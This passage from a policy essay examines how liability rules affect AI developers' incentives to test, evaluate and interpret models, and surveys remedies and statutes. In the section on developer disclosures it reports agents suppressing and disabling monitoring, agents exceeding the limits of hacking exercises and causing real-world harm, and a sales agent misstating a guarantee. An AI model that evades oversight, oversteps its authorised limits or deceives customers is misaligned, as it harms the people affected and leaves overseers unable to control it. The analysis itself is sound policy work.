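An employer that tests its model and switches to a fairer one can more easily justify any inequality that remains. If that defence works, testing still costs only $3 million. But an employer that finds a fairer version that is equally good and rejects it gives the claimants the alternative they need to win. Employers therefore benefit from searching for fairer models mainly when they are prepared to use what they find.

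Keeping test results secret protects companies that test. Workday, for example, succeeded in withholding its bias-testing data. But secrecy also leaves rejected applicants with as little evidence as before, so it doesn't make it any riskier for a company not to test.

### What interpretability adds

An evaluation might show that a sales agent lies in two conversations out of a hundred, but not why. Interpretability may reveal the cause, suggest a better fix or show what the agent was apparently trying to do, and each of these has a different legal value.

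Suppose the developer in the earlier example has found its flaw and paid for the partial fix, leaving $30 million of harm. An interpretability study would cost $2 million and always reveal the cause. One time in four, knowing the cause would also let the developer remove the remaining harm at no further cost. On average the study would prevent $7.5 million of harm, so its benefit to society would exceed its cost. Leaving punitive damages aside, the developer's costs are as follows.

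| Rule | Without the study ($ million) | With the study ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, and victims can already prove causation | 30 | 24.5 |
| Strict liability, and victims can prove causation one time in five unless the study reveals the cause | 6 | 24.5 |
| Negligence, and the developer has already taken reasonable care | 0 | 2 |

When victims can already prove causation, strict liability gives the developer a reason to pay for research that will probably fail, because the developer gains whenever it succeeds. The same rule strongly discourages the research if victims can't prove causation, because three times out of four the harm still happens and the developer now has a document explaining how its agent caused it. Ramakrishnan's objection applies more to interpretability than to evaluation, because an evaluation usually shows a general tendency, while a study of the agent's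 internals might explain a particular accident.

Negligence gives a careful developer no reason to run the study. Although a claimant could argue that skipping it was careless, since it cost $2 million and would have prevented $7.5 million of harm on average, she would also have to show that it would probably have prevented her injury. One chance in four is not enough unless the court relaxes that requirement. Negligence gives developers more reason to run evaluations, because they are more reliable, competitors already use them, and an expert can run one afterwards to show what it would have found.

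This would change if the study lowered the cost of the same partial fix, say from $20 million to $5 million. The developer would then save $13 million after paying for the study, under any rule that made it fix the flaw. Negligence therefore gives developers more reason to fund interpretability work that saves money than work that makes an agent safer than courts require.

Strict liability gives developers more reason than negligence does to invent new methods of finding flaws. A strictly liable developer pays for harm even if no existing method could have revealed the flaw, so it gains if its researchers invent one that can. Under negligence, a developer is usually not liable if no such method existed, and the European Union's state-of-the-art defence gives similar protection. Publishing a new method could even increase a developer's own risk of liability, because courts might then expect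 every developer to use it.

Evidence of an agent's motive can help or hurt its developer. If an evaluation caught the sales agent misstating the boiler guarantee, the error could still be an honest mistake. Interpretability could make that explanation much weaker by showing that the agent had internally represented the correct figure. This finding would not prove that anyone at the developer wanted to deceive customers, but a developer that then released the agent unchanged could no longer say it did not know about the problem. Under a rule that requires knowledge for liability, the developer would have been legally safer not to investigate.

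The finding might also show that the agent had simply misread the guarantee. The developer could then use it as evidence under rules that depend on the agent's apparent state of mind, such as Ramakrishnan's proposed duty or the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to write. These rules reward developers for being able to explain their agents' behaviour, although developers could wait until after an accident to explain it.

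In a hiring case, a bias test alone would show only the unequal result. Interpretability could help the employer if it showed that the agent was responding to a skill the job requires, but it could badly hurt the employer if it showed that the agent was inferring applicants' sex from their work history and marking women down. An employer that kept using the agent after learning this might face a claim of intentional discrimination, which allows punitive damages.

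### What the model leaves out

Shavell assumes a business that has no insurance and is indifferent to risk, but many real companies buy insurance because they dislike risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that this can make testing less attractive. In the original example, an untested developer could insure itself under strict liability for a fixed premium of $10 million. If it tested, it would have a 90% chance of paying $1 million and a 10% chance of paying $21 million. A cautious company might prefer the fixed premium, though it would have to dislike uncertainty a great deal to give up an average saving of $7 million.

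The effect matters more when testing saves less, and insurers could reduce it. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe a policy that charges everyone the same premium and gives a rebate to businesses that investigate, find a serious danger and pay for the extra precautions. The insurer would have to be able to check that a developer had done this. The model also leaves out the weaker incentives of a developer that could not pay for the harm.

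Real tests miss some flaws and raise some false alarms. If the $1 million test found only 60% of flaws, the developer's average cost with testing would be $6.2 million, because it would still sometimes release a flawed agent and pay $100 million. If the test also raised a false alarm for one sound agent in ten, and the developer responded with a $20 million fix, the average cost would rise to $8 million. That is still less than the $10 million average without testing, but the saving has fallen from $7 million to $2 million, so a small doubt about whether victims can prove their case would lead the developer to skip the test.

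The model also treats a company as one person with one set of costs. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that thorough testing offers some protection in court, but they mostly can't make that argument under strict liability. The same lawyers may advise engineers not to write down what they find. Bad test results can also hurt a company commercially by damaging its reputation, even if nobody sues.

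Shavell's most important omission for AI may be what people learn only from using a product. He assumes that more testing can settle whether a product is dangerous before its release, and that only the business learns the answer. Goeschl and Pfrommer cite a 1998 study which found that more than half of approved drugs had serious side effects that clinical trials had missed. In their own two-period model, if enough people use a new technology in the first period, everyone knows in the second whether it is dangerous.

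In that model, strict liability can stop a technology before anyone learns whether it is safe. This happens when every possible user expects to gain less from the technology than they would pay for the harm it causes. A negligence rule can do better if the information from early use is valuable enough, because careful early users do not pay for the accidents they cause. Goeschl and Pfrommer find that strict liability is the better rule when the stakes are large and some people would use the technology even under strict liability.

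Their argument has the uncomfortable consequence that the victims of early accidents suffer the harm everyone else learns from. That may be tolerable for an agent that sometimes orders the wrong groceries, since its mistakes are small, frequent and easy to correct. But the chance to learn from accidents is a poor reason to excuse a developer whose agent could do enormous damage the first time its flaw appears.

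## Evidence on whether liability encourages testing, and proposed remedies

Shavell's model predicts that a business will avoid testing its product when ignorance protects it from liability. Few people have checked whether real businesses behave this way. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, found no earlier attempt to measure how liability rules affect testing for harms that take years to appear.

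### Chemicals that nobody tested

Wagner, an American law professor, partly blames the rule about causation for manufacturers' failure to test. Someone who gets cancer after working with a chemical must produce research showing that the chemical can cause it. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but it can usually avoid liability by not doing it. If it does the research and finds a danger, it gives claimants the evidence they lacked.

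There was certainly little testing. More than 80% of the chemicals on the market had no toxicity research. Wagner also compared the number of patents mentioning each of 43 chemicals on a federal right-to-know list with the number of published safety studies. Patent mentions typically outnumbered toxicity studies by between ten and a thousand to one. Chemicals that appeared in more patents had barely more long-term animal studies (the correlation was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Researchers at universities and research institutes wrote 95% of the 195 human studies whose authorship she could trace.

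This is good evidence that manufacturers published little safety research, but weak evidence about why they published so little. All 43 chemicals were subject to much the same law on causation, so comparing them cannot show whether a different rule would have led to more testing. Customers rarely know whether a chemical has a safety record, which would discourage testing even if nobody could sue. Wagner also chose the chemicals from a group with unusually little safety information. She acknowledges that companies may have tested in secret or paid for some of the university research, though she thinks widespread secret testing is unlikely.

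A more useful comparison is with drugs, food additives and pesticides. Their makers can be sued in the same courts but do much more testing, because the law requires it before they can sell these products.

Wagner limits her argument mainly to illnesses that appear long after exposure and have many possible causes. A break-in by an AI agent is different, because logs may identify the agent within days. Cases where a chatbot may have contributed to a suicide, or a hiring agent to an applicant's rejection, are more like those illnesses, because the plaintiff may never be able to prove what caused the harm.

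### Lawsuits that bring conduct to light

Even if liability discourages testing, lawsuits can reveal what a company did. Jacob and Shapira, in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), argue that negligence reveals more than strict liability. A negligence trial examines whether the defendant could have avoided the harm and how the defendant compares with others in its field, which is information that customers, regulators and employees can use. A strict liability trial may establish only that the defendant's activity caused the harm.

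Most of this evidence comes from medicine. Some doctors' organisations lobbied in the 1990s to replace negligence with strict liability, apparently because doctors feared for their reputations more than they feared paying damages, which insurers cover. Obstetricians treated fewer privately insured patients after a court found them negligent. In Israel, defendants paid more to settle malpractice claims than courts awarded in matching cases, which would make sense if they were paying to avoid a public finding.

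Jacob and Shapira call this "only suggestive evidence". It supports the claim that defendants fear exposure, but a company with that fear might test more carefully or might keep fewer records. Most cases also settle, usually confidentially, so the public often learns nothing. Evidence about cars is more relevant. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds that found private lawsuits had directly helped to start safety recalls. This shows that lawyers uncovered defects, but not that manufacturers looked harder for them.

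### What happened when liability changed

The best way to measure the effect of liability is to watch what companies do when the law changes. Researchers have done this for disclosure more than for safety testing. A 1995 American law made securities fraud harder to plead and protected companies' forecasts from some lawsuits. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that technology and drug companies issued more forecasts in the year after the law passed. Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang found in 2018 that companies also disclosed more after their states made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. The second study is stronger because the states acted in different years, which makes a national trend a less likely explanation.

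Both studies suggest that fear of lawsuits can suppress voluntary disclosure. But companies publish forecasts partly to attract investors, and few would publish a dangerous test result for that reason.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined which industrial sites reported their own violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency in return for lower penalties. These self-reports are more like AI incident reports. Sites were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The study cannot count violations that nobody looked for, but it suggests that legal protection works best when there is also a real chance of getting caught.

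### What AI developers have disclosed

OpenAI has published technical reports on the Hugging Face attack and descriptions of other incidents. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California counts 27 publicly disclosed incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, while the company acknowledged more than 80 to investigators.

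The state is using both numbers against OpenAI, along with some of the company's own research. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. A month later it published a finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the Attorney General cites both publications. OpenAI's spokesperson defends the company by pointing to its "extensive and transparent effort" to understand such behaviour.

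Publishing less might not protect a developer, because the California Attorney General also criticizes OpenAI for withholding information, saying that it answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation it proves, as well as any profits from the alleged violations. If the court treats misleading assurances as the violations, an honest incident report could cost a developer much less than a false promise of safety.

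OpenAI also uses its testing as a defence. In its reply to Adam Raine's parents, it says that GPT-4o passed "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" and refers to a safety scorecard it had published. The family criticises the testing, alleging that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release the model a day before a Google launch. The case shows that OpenAI expects its testing to help it in court, but not that it tested for that reason.

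Anthropic's record shows how much a disclosure depends on which transcripts the developer searches. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and, on 30 July, reported three cases of unauthorised access. In August, while preparing material for METR, the outside evaluation organisation, staff came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth case, dating from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had its Claude model review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

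The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, was the first to find another problem. On 4 August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had exceeded the limits of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

In November four nonprofits cited these disclosures in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with four examples, all involving OpenAI or Anthropic, including an attempt to hack a university library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The other three companies may have had fewer incidents or searched for them less.

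### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside review should make a developer's account more trustworthy if the reviewers can see enough. Anthropic argues in its published risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In October METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk in July was low. This was their best guess, and they based it mainly on the models not being capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

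That is serious criticism, and Anthropic let METR publish it despite having the right to veto the review. But the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning better than its facts.

METR had much more access for a second project, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust, but it gives them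 more information than Anthropic's own report did.

Review can also change what a developer says. METR (2026) found the argument in Anthropic's February report inadequately supported and expected the company to revise the public version. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Developers take part in these arrangements voluntarily and can decline future ones.

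Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contained some damaging admissions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) lists direct training on misaligned behaviour and a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. He credits Anthropic with revealing things it did not have to, assuming it did not leave out the worst.

### Why disclosures cannot reveal what nobody examined

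That assumption is hard to check. Each of these incidents became public because a victim noticed it, a tester reported it, or a developer searched for it. Suppose one developer's agents escape 100 times a year and the developer finds 80 of the escapes, while a second developer's agents escape 400 times and it finds only 20. The public record would then show four times as many escapes for the first developer, even though the second developer's agents escape four times as often.

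A test that nobody ran leaves even less evidence, because there is no transcript or result. Minutes or emails might show that staff proposed a test and managers refused it, but if nobody proposed it, there may be no document. The disclosures also don't show how much liability mattered. OpenAI and Anthropic also had reasons to reassure customers, governments and their own employees, and might have published the same reports without any threat of a lawsuit.

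### Making ignorance expensive

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer that loses a lawsuit pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or if it had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors might have to pay personally if the company had no outside evaluators or had ignored a safeguard that a comparable developer already used.

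These damages would encourage testing, whereas ordinary punitive damages discourage it because they fall mainly on developers that knew about a danger. In the earlier example of a hidden $100 million flaw, testing cost the developer $3 million on average, while skipping the test cost only $2 million if victims could prove causation one time in five. Doubling the damages for failing to investigate would raise the cost of skipping the test to $4 million, so the developer would test.

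But if victims could prove causation only one time in twenty, damages would have to be more than six times as large. Extra damages are therefore least effective when victims lose because a test was never run. Ramakrishnan doubts that they would be enough. He also warns that a developer facing ruin over one disaster might take larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

A court could instead order the missing research, a measure the law professor Alexandra Lahav calls a "knowledge remedy". Wagner (2022) builds on the idea in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, arguing that liability should make companies investigate harms they have deliberately avoided learning about. The remedy works better for a chemical that stays on sale for decades than for an AI model that its developer may replace before the study is finished.

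Rane's proposed presumptions would put a developer that had not tested its model at a disadvantage from the start of a lawsuit, which would remove much of the incentive not to test. To rebut them, the developer would need independent tests on a representative sample of the model's real uses, with published data and code, and another review before anyone used the model for a new purpose.

Sampling real uses is practical for a hiring tool, because testers can find out who applies and for which jobs. It is much harder for a general assistant, whose users may ask it to do almost anything. Publishing every test also has risks. Details of a model's hacking ability could help criminals, and a developer could train its next model to pass a published test without making the model safer.

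### Protecting developers that test

American lending law takes the opposite approach and reduces the legal risk of discovering a problem. Since 1996, a lender that voluntarily tests itself for discrimination has been able to keep the results from regulators and claimants. If the test shows that the lender probably broke the law, the lender must take appropriate corrective action to keep this privilege. It also loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defence.

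The test must also create new information, so sending people to pose as borrowers qualifies but analysing existing loan files does not. A lender could probably protect the results of giving its AI agent pairs of invented applicants who differed only in sex, but it could not protect a comparison of how the agent had treated real men and women. Claimants can therefore still seek the real lending records and analyse them themselves.

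This privilege is better for the public than the secrecy Workday obtained for its bias tests, which depended on lawyers' involvement and didn't require the company to fix what the tests found. The privilege's main weakness is that it doesn't penalize a lender that never tests. If a company already faces no penalty for not knowing what tests would show, protecting the results gives it little reason to pay for tests.

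The policy writer Dean Ball proposes a larger reward for developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025). Private bodies licensed by the government would set safety standards and certify developers that chose to join. Certification would protect developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. If a certifier became too lenient, the government could withdraw its licence, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection.

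Certifiers could update their tests faster than a legislature could, and developers would have a strong reason to pass them. But developers would choose their certifiers, so certifiers might compete by offering easier tests. A certified developer would also have less reason to look for dangers outside the standard. People hurt by misuse would lose a legal claim they now have. Because the protection covers misuse, it would give a developer little reward for discovering that its agents might break into computers without being told to.

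Outside researchers can look for problems that developers would prefer to ignore, but many companies' terms of use forbid some kinds of testing. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for good-faith safety work. The Justice Department tells prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the federal hacking law, but that policy does not prevent private lawsuits.

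The advantage of this remedy is that the developer no longer chooses every question to investigate. But outsiders have limited access and can often only send a model messages, like the team that failed in Anthropic's auditing experiment. They usually cannot test unreleased models at all, such as those behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Duties to test before any harm

A statute can require evaluations even if no one has a legal claim. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all impose duties on developers of the most powerful models, which they identify partly by the number of calculations used in training.

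| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Evaluations | Publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results when releasing a model | Publish and follow a similar plan | Run and document up-to-date evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
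| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which must explain how they decide whether a model is dangerous and disclose whether they use outside evaluators, though they do not have to use any. The Attorney General can penalise a company for breaking its own plan or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can lower its risk of a penalty by committing to less in its plan.

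The California law covers models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. But the law defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and neither happened at Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could dispute whether the July attack met that description. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and such a report could reveal that managers had cancelled a test.

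New York's law is similar, with a shorter reporting deadline and a new state office to oversee developers.

The EU goes further and requires the evaluation itself for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training computation exceeds a set threshold. If the developer's information is inadequate, the European Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A voluntary code of practice also asks developers to use outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Requiring evaluation is the most direct answer to the problem Wagner described, because a developer cannot comply by avoiding tests. But regulators must decide what counts as an up-to-date evaluation, and much of the expertise is inside the companies they regulate.

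None of the three laws requires interpretability research. The closest rule is in the EU Act's separate section on high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools. It requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output and use it properly, but a developer could meet that requirement by providing good instructions, without examining the model's internal computations. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026.

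A general duty to explain a model's behaviour would be hard to enforce while researchers often cannot explain it themselves. A duty to preserve the model and its logs after a serious incident would be much easier to meet, and would let experts examine them later with better methods.
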